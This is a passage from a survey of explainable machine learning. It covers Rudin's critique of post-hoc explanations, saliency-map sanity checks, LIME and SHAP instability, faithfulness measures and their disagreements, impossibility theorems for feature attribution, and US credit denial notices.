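Some methods for studying network internals also change the network. Schwalbe and Finzel describe semantic bottlenecks as a post-hoc approach, but the method inserts a new layer into a trained network, with one dimension for each named concept, and retrains parts of the network around it. In its 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI trained networks with most of their weights set to zero to make circuits easier to find. Searching such a network for circuits is post-hoc, but training it this way is explainable modelling.

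## The objection that explanations misdescribe the model, 2018 to 2020

By 2018, researchers had many methods for explaining black-box models but few ways to check whether the explanations were true. Critics argued that post-hoc explanations must misdescribe the model at least some of the time. Experiments from the same period showed that some popular methods gave explanations that barely depended on the model, or that changed from one run to the next.

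### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues against using black boxes with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant parole. The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, people could use it instead, and the black box would be unnecessary.
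3. If people do need the black box, its explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. People can't tell which explanations are wrong, so they can't know whether to trust the explanation or the black box.
5. A model that is interpretable by design provides its own explanation, which is faithful, and such a model is often just as accurate.

An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. A judge who reads the explanation for one defendant cannot tell whether it is wrong in that case.

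Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate could match such a model fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are Black". The rule would mislead the judge and the defendant into thinking the model uses race.

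Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. By Rudin's account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear, and that it may not use race except through age and criminal history. Outsiders can't check by inspecting COMPAS, because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

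Other explanations are too incomplete to be useful. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps highlight almost the same areas, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not why it would assign one label rather than the other.

The claim about accuracy rests on several cases. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A three-rule list produced by the CORELS algorithm predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

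In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that readable models did as well as explained black boxes on this data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

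Rudin limits the claim mainly to structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning) and concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computation to build. Rudin hypothesizes that readable models do so well because a dataset often allows many different models of similar accuracy, and a large and varied set of models probably includes a readable one.

### Randomising a network's weights and labels

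If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The weight test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original. The largest network tested, Inception v3, which classifies photographs, was randomised in 17 stages. The smaller networks recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing.

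For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues changed substantially in both tests, as did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse map of important regions. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed; its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

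The results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network in stages, many pixels switched between counting for and against the class, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately. But when they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages.

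In a model that is just a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient is the list of weights, so random weights produce a gradient map of random noise. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values brings the image back. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their products are also zero and the shape of the digit appears whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph.

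Later work mostly confirmed this pattern. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the multiplication method so that its maps respond much more strongly to random weights. The outline of a digit also disappears from the maps if the network was trained on randomised data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still presents both tests as ways to evaluate saliency methods.

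Failing the weight test is strong evidence against a method, because a map that ignores the weights can't show what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, because even random noise generated from the weights would change when the weights did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as evidence that they show what the model sees, but the test can't establish that.

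### Repeated runs of LIME

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's random sampling changes its explanations, using a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 altered inputs each time, and asked for the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

*DLIME* (2019) uses the Jaccard distance to report how much the lists of features differed over ten runs. This distance is the share of the features named in either of two lists that appear in only one of them.

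| Data | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.43% | 57.95% |
| Liver patients | 17.87% | 55.00% |

Two lists of five features that share only three differ by 57%, about as much as the lists for the neural networks did. But each figure comes from a single test case, so the table can't show how common such large differences are.

More samples reduce the randomness. S-LIME tests whether each feature's lead over the next is large enough to be reliable, and if not, it calculates how many samples to use. If the lead is half as large as the test requires, S-LIME needs four times as many samples. Adding samples doesn't help if two features are equally important. For applicant 2 in the loan model, steady income and low debt have the same effect, so if LIME had to name only one feature, its choice would be random. Two runs could then name different features without either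 being wrong.

DLIME uses existing training examples instead of random samples, so its explanations never vary between runs. But consistent explanations can still be false, and according to *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020), DLIME may approximate the model badly where there are few training examples.

Visani and colleagues tested LIME on a model that predicted which borrowers would fail to repay, using data on 56,311 people from several Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on the same borrower and measured how often the runs chose the same seven features, and how often their coefficients agreed within the margin of error. With well-chosen settings, the explanations were consistent, and the main reasons for the prediction were the borrower's good credit bureau score and lack of unpaid instalments in the past year. When the neighbourhood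 width and another setting were poorly chosen, every run gave a different explanation. A lender could therefore avoid much of the problem, but only by running LIME more than once and comparing the explanations.

Some differences between explanations come from choices that more samples can't settle. When LIME covers patches of an image, for example, someone has to choose what replaces them. *GLIME* (2023) compares six options, including black, white and the patch's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard index between the lists of most important patches stayed below 0.7, where 1 means the lists are identical. SHAP values can also vary, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists correlated features, sampling and shifts in the data as reasons.

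### Tiny changes to the input

Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near an input *x* for the other input *x*′ that maximises

(change in the explanation) / (distance between *x* and *x*′).

In one example, a network classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the probability was 0.7307, but the saliency map looked completely different. Across the experiments, methods that query the model with altered inputs, especially LIME, tended to be less stable than methods that use gradients. Both LIME and SHAP were stable when the model was linear.

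Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst case, but random noise can also have a large effect. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, normally on a scale from 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 for gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so a person might still notice the same general region.

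Ghorbani and colleagues point out that these results do not show that the methods are broken. A gradient map describes how the network responds to small changes at one exact input. If the network responds differently at a nearby input, a correct map must differ too. For example, the loan model approves both applicant 1, who meets all three conditions, and applicant 2, who meets only two. No single change would get applicant 1 refused, but applicant 2 would be refused if she lacked either her steady income or her low debt. A faithful account of which changes matter is therefore different for each applicant, even though they differ in only one answer and get the same decision.

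Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer looking for faults needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject the model was trained on needs the influences that stay consistent across similar inputs.

Averaging makes explanations more stable. SmoothGrad adds noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the change in the explanation is at most

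(the model's largest gradient / 2σ) × (the change in the input),

where σ is the amount of noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit. But the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider area, which may differ from its behaviour at the input in question.

All these errors are accidental, but Zhou and colleagues note that people can also use explanations to hide a model's bias.

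### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

The experiments show that particular methods can mislead people, but Rudin makes the stronger claim that "Explanations must be wrong." The loan model is a counterexample. The rule "approve if at least two of the three conditions hold" gives the model's output for all eight kinds of applicant and correctly represents what that output depends on. It is also shorter than a description of the three weights, the threshold and how they combine.

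Rudin anticipates such cases and replies that the original model would then be interpretable, so nobody would need it. This is good advice for the lender, which could now use the rule instead of the weights. But the lender found the rule only by training a model and examining its four numbers. A faithful explanation can make a model unnecessary, but a post-hoc method has to find the explanation first. Craven and Shavlik's experiments with TREPAN support a similar point, because the trees they extracted from neural networks were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. Rudin also accepts that black boxes can be useful for discovering patterns, as long as they are not the final product.

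But the counterexample has only eight possible inputs. A large network may have no exact equivalent that a person could read, and Thrun doubted that every network has one. So Rudin's claim may be true of most large models, though not of all models.

The argument also assumes that an explanation is a second model. Many are not, and these can be incomplete without being wrong. "Had your debt been low, the model would have approved you" is true of applicant 5, but nobody could use it to process other applications. Thrun's rules for the robot arm covered only some positions but were correct for all of those.

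Rudin separately objects to counterfactuals because the most useful one depends on the person. One applicant might find it easier to save money, another to get a better-paid job. The lender doesn't know which is easier for her, and the applicant may not either until she tries.

### Approximations with a known error

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if people know how wrong it is, and where. The surrogate that approves everyone with a steady income differs from the loan model on two of the eight kinds of applicant, 4 and 5. A lender that knows this can safely use the surrogate for the other six. With a real black box, nobody has the full list of differences, so people must rely on measurements. *OptiLIME* (2020), for example, looks for the most stable LIME explanation that still fits the model well enough near the input, and measures both stability and fit.

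In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a broader measurement. They turn an explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gives for each feature, then check how closely this predictor matches the model on new data.

For the loan model, the predictor built from partial dependence starts from the average approval rate of 1/2, adds 1/4 for each condition that holds and subtracts 1/4 for each that doesn't. This gives the same scores as LIME's sum with equal weights, so the R² is again 0.75. But if scores above 1/2 count as approval, the predictor makes the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant. It misses interactions between the conditions, such as a third one making no difference once two are met.

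Selbæk and Hammer built predictors from explanations of four kinds of black box (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real datasets. The average R² was 0.798 for SHAP, 0.713 for accumulated local effects, 0.702 for partial dependence and 0.540 for LIME. When they shuffled the effects so that they no longer matched their feature values, every score fell below zero, which shows that the scores depend on what the explanations contain.

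They also offer a response to Rudin. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible summary of the model that treats each feature separately, so rescaling the curves can't improve the fit. An improvement from rescaling is therefore a sign that correlated features may have distorted the curves. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.3 between features, rescaling improved R² by about 1% to 2%. With a correlation of 0.85, the improvement ranged from 4% to 59%, depending on the kind of model.

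Selbæk and Hammer consider the loss of 1% to 2% typical of real tables. Their own results suggest it can be larger, because rescaling raised the score for partial dependence on the real datasets from 0.702 to 0.805, an improvement of about 15%. All these figures are averages. A lender can use them to decide how far to trust a method in general, but the judge in Rudin's example still wouldn't know whether the explanation for one defendant was wrong.

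### The accuracy cost of a readable model

Selbæk and Hammer also compared the predictors with the true outcomes, which gives an estimate of how much predictive performance people lose by choosing a readable model. They used AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
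| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Built from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.500 |

The additive model is interpretable by design because it adds up one curve per feature. It correctly ranks 900 out of 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case, and the black box correctly ranks 917. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, because it keeps the extra accuracy and its explanations convey almost as much about the outcome as the additive model does.

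This only partly answers Rudin's objection. The additive model's curves describe its own predictions exactly, whereas the predictor built from SHAP leaves about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs unexplained. That fifth includes the interactions that probably give the black box much of its advantage. People who choose the black box therefore get slightly better predictions but a less complete explanation of them.

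The size of the accuracy gap is also uncertain. It could be wider if the readable models were compared with the best of the four black boxes on each dataset instead of their average, and narrower if the readable models included a few interactions. Rudin objects more generally to comparing models on fixed datasets, because this leaves out the improvements people make to the data after reading a model.

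Other studies of tabular data have found gaps of different sizes. On the Italian loan data, Visani and colleagues found that gradient boosting beat logistic regression by more than 3 points on the Gini index, a common measure in credit scoring. This is roughly 0.015 in AUC, close to Selbæk and Hammer's 0.017. Several researchers on the Visani study worked for CRIF, a credit information company that helped to fund it. The gap was larger in Eshbaugh's insurance example, where the network's R² was 0.87 and the linear model's was 0.78. Rudin found no gap in the FICO contest or in the comparison with COMPAS.

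Since the gap varies so much, it makes sense to measure it for each application. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A stricter version would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

Two equally accurate rules could still treat applicants differently. Suppose the people who repay are those who meet at least two of the lender's three conditions. A rule that approves everyone with a steady income is then correct for six of the eight kinds of applicant, and so is a rule that approves everyone with low debt. But the two rules give different decisions for four of the eight, so a lender that switched from one to the other would change its decisions about many people without becoming more accurate.

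None of these scores measure whether people understand the explanations. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that a method could spread its content over forty features, score well and be useless in practice. Their procedure takes the exact value from every curve and adds up the results, which few people looking at a page of plots would do. One of their datasets has 57 features, so even the readable additive model could have 57 curves.

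## Measuring faithfulness and its limits, 2019 to 2026

People can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable, but they usually can't see whether it accurately describes the model. From 2019, researchers proposed a series of scores to measure this accuracy, called faithfulness. Most are calculated by changing a model's input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Which explanation rates best often depends on the score used, and much of the later research is about why.

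### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with systems that write a reason for each decision. These systems learn to write reasons from explanations that people wrote. If a lender trained one on old letters from loan officers, its reasons would sound like a loan officer's, whatever its decisions depended on. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness has legal consequences. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because a persuasive explanation can convince people even when the model is wrong.

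*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that scores plausibility and faithfulness separately. It contains seven collections of texts, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Such a selection of passages is called a rationale. The overlap between a method's rationale and the human one measures plausibility, but it can't establish faithfulness, because the model may have reached its answer from other words.

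### Deleting the important words

To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete parts of the text and run the model again. They use two scores, both based on the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = output for the whole text − output without the rationale

sufficiency = output for the whole text − output for the rationale alone

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needs those words, and low sufficiency, because it needs little else.

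The loan model shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. Suppose that deleting a condition means setting it to "no". Applicant 2 has a steady income, low debt and a short credit history, and the model approves her. If the rationale is just "steady income", deleting it makes the model refuse her, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible score. Keeping only her steady income also makes the model refuse her, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible score. "Steady income" is therefore a faithful explanation if it means that her approval depended on her income, but not if it means that her income was enough by itself.

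A rationale that names all three conditions gets perfect scores on both measures for any approved applicant, so the scores are useful only for comparing rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Feature attributions give each feature a number, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a way to test the numbers themselves. They change the input *x* by some amount *I*, use the attribution φ to predict how far the model's output *f* will fall, and compare the prediction with the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared error:

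infidelity = average of (*I* · φ − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])².

A lower score is better, but the evaluator must choose which changes to try. The table compares two LIME attributions for applicant 2 under two such choices. The first attribution uses a very small neighbourhood, and the second weights all eight applicants equally.

| Attribution (income, debt, history) | Infidelity when one random answer changes | Infidelity when a random applicant replaces her |
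|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The first attribution correctly predicts the effect of any single change to applicant 2. But if applicant 8, who meets none of the conditions, replaces her, it predicts a fall of 2 in an output that can fall by at most 1. The second attribution is wrong about each of these single changes but more accurate on average across all the applicants.

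Yeh and colleagues proved that many existing methods have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of input changes. Gradients are optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, while Shapley values are optimal for switching off groups of features with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses. A good score may therefore only mean that the method and the test rest on the same assumptions.

Yeh and colleagues also measured how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score on this measure, so stability alone is not a useful goal. But they found that moderate smoothing often made explanations more stable and lowered their infidelity.

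### Inputs the model never saw

If a model's output changes when the most important words are removed from a film review, the cause could be the missing information or the strangeness of the remaining text. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DocXEval* with models that read documents using their words, layout and appearance. Each kind of input needs its own replacement to represent missing information. To compare combinations of replacements, they replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measured how well the models still performed.

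Unnatural inputs also make the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a model a detector that recognises whether a text is whole, a rationale alone, or what remains after deleting one. The model's outputs change only in the last two cases, so its predictive performance stays the same. On the clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of LIME's rationales from 0.16 to 0.66, and that of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, about four times LIME's original score.

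Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a method by Hooker and colleagues, deals with unnatural inputs by retraining the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe it as retraining with and without the features that an explanation ranks as most important. If those features matter, the model trained without them should do worse. That model is trained only on inputs that lack these features, so such inputs resemble its training data.

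But retraining produces a different model from the one the explanation describes. Suppose steady income and low debt always go together among the lender's applicants. A model retrained without income could make the same decisions from debt, so income would appear unimportant in the test even though the original model used it. Krishna and colleagues also point out that people who need explanations often can't retrain the model because they have no access to it.

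Some researchers have tested the measures themselves. Saifullah and colleagues compared 17 of them and found moderate to strong agreement between several faithfulness measures. They found monotonicity unreliable, along with a version of infidelity that uses a noisy reference input. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts to test which measures would detect it. Infidelity failed to do so when they shuffled the explanations' values. The damaged explanations scored better than the intact ones on complexity and sparseness, two measures that reward simplicity.

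### The choice of reference point

The earlier calculation of applicant 2's Shapley values compared her with the average of all eight kinds of applicant. Comparing her with particular applicants gives different values.

| Compared with | Steady income | Low debt | Short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all eight | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/6 | +1/2 |
| Applicant 8, who meets no conditions | +1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | +1 |
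| Applicant 7, who has only a long history | +2/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 | +1 |
| Applicant 1, who meets all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. Her short history counts against her in the first and third rows but not in the second, because applicant 8 has a short history too. In the last row, both applicants get the same decision, so there is no difference to divide up.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices like this one. They argue that when two methods give different attributions, asking which is correct usually makes no sense until someone specifies the assumptions. Another such choice is whether to take the known features into account when filling in the unknown ones. If steady income and low debt always go together, applicant 2's short history gets 0 with this adjustment and −1/12 without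 it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices alongside results.

How faithful an explanation appears also depends on what counts as a match with the model. The linear surrogate that weights all eight applicants equally explains only 75% of the variance in the loan model's outputs, but it reproduces all eight decisions if scores above 1/2 count as approval. Someone who wants to predict decisions could call it completely faithful, but someone who wants to know how close an applicant came to refusal could not.

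### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

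The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used enough samples that adding more made little difference, so random sampling explains little of what they found.

- On data about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features of a neural network in roughly opposite orders.
- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top eleven words in the same position.
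- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

Some of these differences arise because the methods measure different things. In the smooth version of the loan model, applicant 2's gradient is 0.39 for all three features, including credit history, because a longer history would raise her score. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives 0.39, 0.39 and 0, because her value for history is 0. The gradient describes how changing a feature would affect her score, while the product roughly describes what her current value contributes compared with a baseline where all three features are 0. A user who sees only the two ranked lists cannot tell that they measure different things.

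In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the product of gradient and input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity.

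*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This spares users some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong. The training also changes the model that people wanted to understand.

Explanations can also disagree when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different kinds of model that make matching predictions and finds that the attributions differ. Models can reach the same predictions from different features, so this need not be an error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) finds that dividing a numerical feature such as age into three bands shifts about 5% of SHAP's total attribution in a typical case. This reordered features in the middle of the ranking, but the top features never moved. Using five or more bands changed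 LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME did.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Many people use attributions to work out what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can't guarantee an answer to this question. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs.
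- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes as one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value. For example, the output might rise with income or fall with it. The theorem has two conditions:

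- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the current one, and some reference inputs lie outside the distance in question. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof extends to features with more than a few separate values.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to include models that behave in either way nearby and follow simple piecewise linear functions further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

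Any rule for deciding from the attribution alone then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it switches to the second when the second is true. Both are calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. No rule has a better guarantee than random guessing.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a lender's score depends only on income, the applicant earns £30,000, and the reference applicant earns £60,000. If the model scores the applicant at 0.5 and the reference applicant at 0.2, completeness fixes the attribution for income at +0.3. A model whose score rises between £25,000 and £35,000 and then drops to 0.2 at £60,000 gets this attribution, and so does one whose score falls steadily as income rises. A £3,000 raise would help the applicant under the first model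 and hurt her under the second. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution whatever value is needed.

Few lenders would want either of these models. If a lender knows that its score never falls as income rises, the class of possible models is not rich enough for the theorem to apply. But that lender doesn't need an attribution to know whether a higher or lower income helps.

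The theorem doesn't cover the loan model because the model has only yes-or-no inputs, but the same kind of mistaken inference is possible. Applicant 2's income gets a score of 0 when she is compared with applicant 1, even though she would be refused without it.

Because a worst-case result doesn't show how methods perform on typical models, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random. For suitable reference inputs, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad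 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

Despite these results, attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. An attribution also still divides the difference from a stated reference among the features, as it does by definition. Someone who wants to know the effect of a particular change, such as the lender asking about a £3,000 raise, can make the change and run the model once. A question that covers a range of changes can take many runs. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change.

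*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't correctly represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It suggests scoring groups of features instead. For applicant 2, a single score for "steady income and low debt" would avoid splitting an effect that needs both.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

More precise measurement may not help when two measures disagree about which explanation is more faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) build a four-feature model that outputs 20 for the input they explain. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scoring features in each as the rationale.

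| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The first attribution correctly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But the model outputs 1 when given only features 1 and 2, and 7 when given only features 2 and 3.

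Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing measures all consist of the same three parts:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which to run the model. Choosing between single changes and random replacements reversed the ranking of applicant 2's two attributions.
- The assessment rule decides what counts as a good result for one comparison. For example, it may score a surrogate on its numerical outputs or only on its decisions.
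- The aggregation rule combines the results. The surrogate that approves everyone with a steady income agrees with the loan model on 6 of 8 applicants, which looks fairly good as an average and fails completely if the worst case decides.

They argue that requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately doesn't settle these choices, because an explanation can be read in more than one way. A list of important features, for example, could mean that the model needs those features to make its prediction or that those features alone are enough. People therefore have to justify a measure by what they will use the explanation for.

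This framework covers only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it leaves out ROAR. It also leaves out claims about how a network computes its answer. If two networks reach identical outputs in different ways, any explanation gets the same score for both on all eight measures. Testing an account of a network's hidden units requires looking inside the network or changing it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

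Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Each notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, which under the official interpretation of the rules must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may choose how to select the reasons and doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the duty applies equally when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation remain in force.

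The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders give their real reasons, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct errors. An unfaithful notice could defeat the first purpose by giving an innocuous reason for a discriminatory decision.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons listed in a credit denial notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice lists the factors that contribute most.

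The researchers illustrate this with a reference profile set at a favourable value, the 75th percentile, for every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference closer to the passing score, which the procedure also allows. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving them, and one of the official examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Comparing someone with an excellent applicant may draw attention to differences that didn't cause the refusal.

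In the loan model, limiting the choice of reference to applicants near the pass mark still leaves more than one option. Applicant 5 has a steady income, high debt and a short history. When she is compared with applicant 1, who meets all three conditions, her debt and history contribute equally to her rejection. Applicants 2 and 3 only just qualify. Comparing her with applicant 2 attributes the rejection entirely to her debt, and comparing her with applicant 3 attributes it entirely to her history. If the notice gives only one reason, that reason depends on which of these two equally suitable references is used. Averaging over everyone who only just qualifies gives debt and history equal weight again.

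Shapley values can also obscure the effect of features that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries and omits the larger joint effect.

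Suppose the applicant needs to lower her score by 3.5. She could do this by correcting either unnamed factor, which would remove the whole 4, but not by correcting only one of the named factors. If the lender's figure for her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

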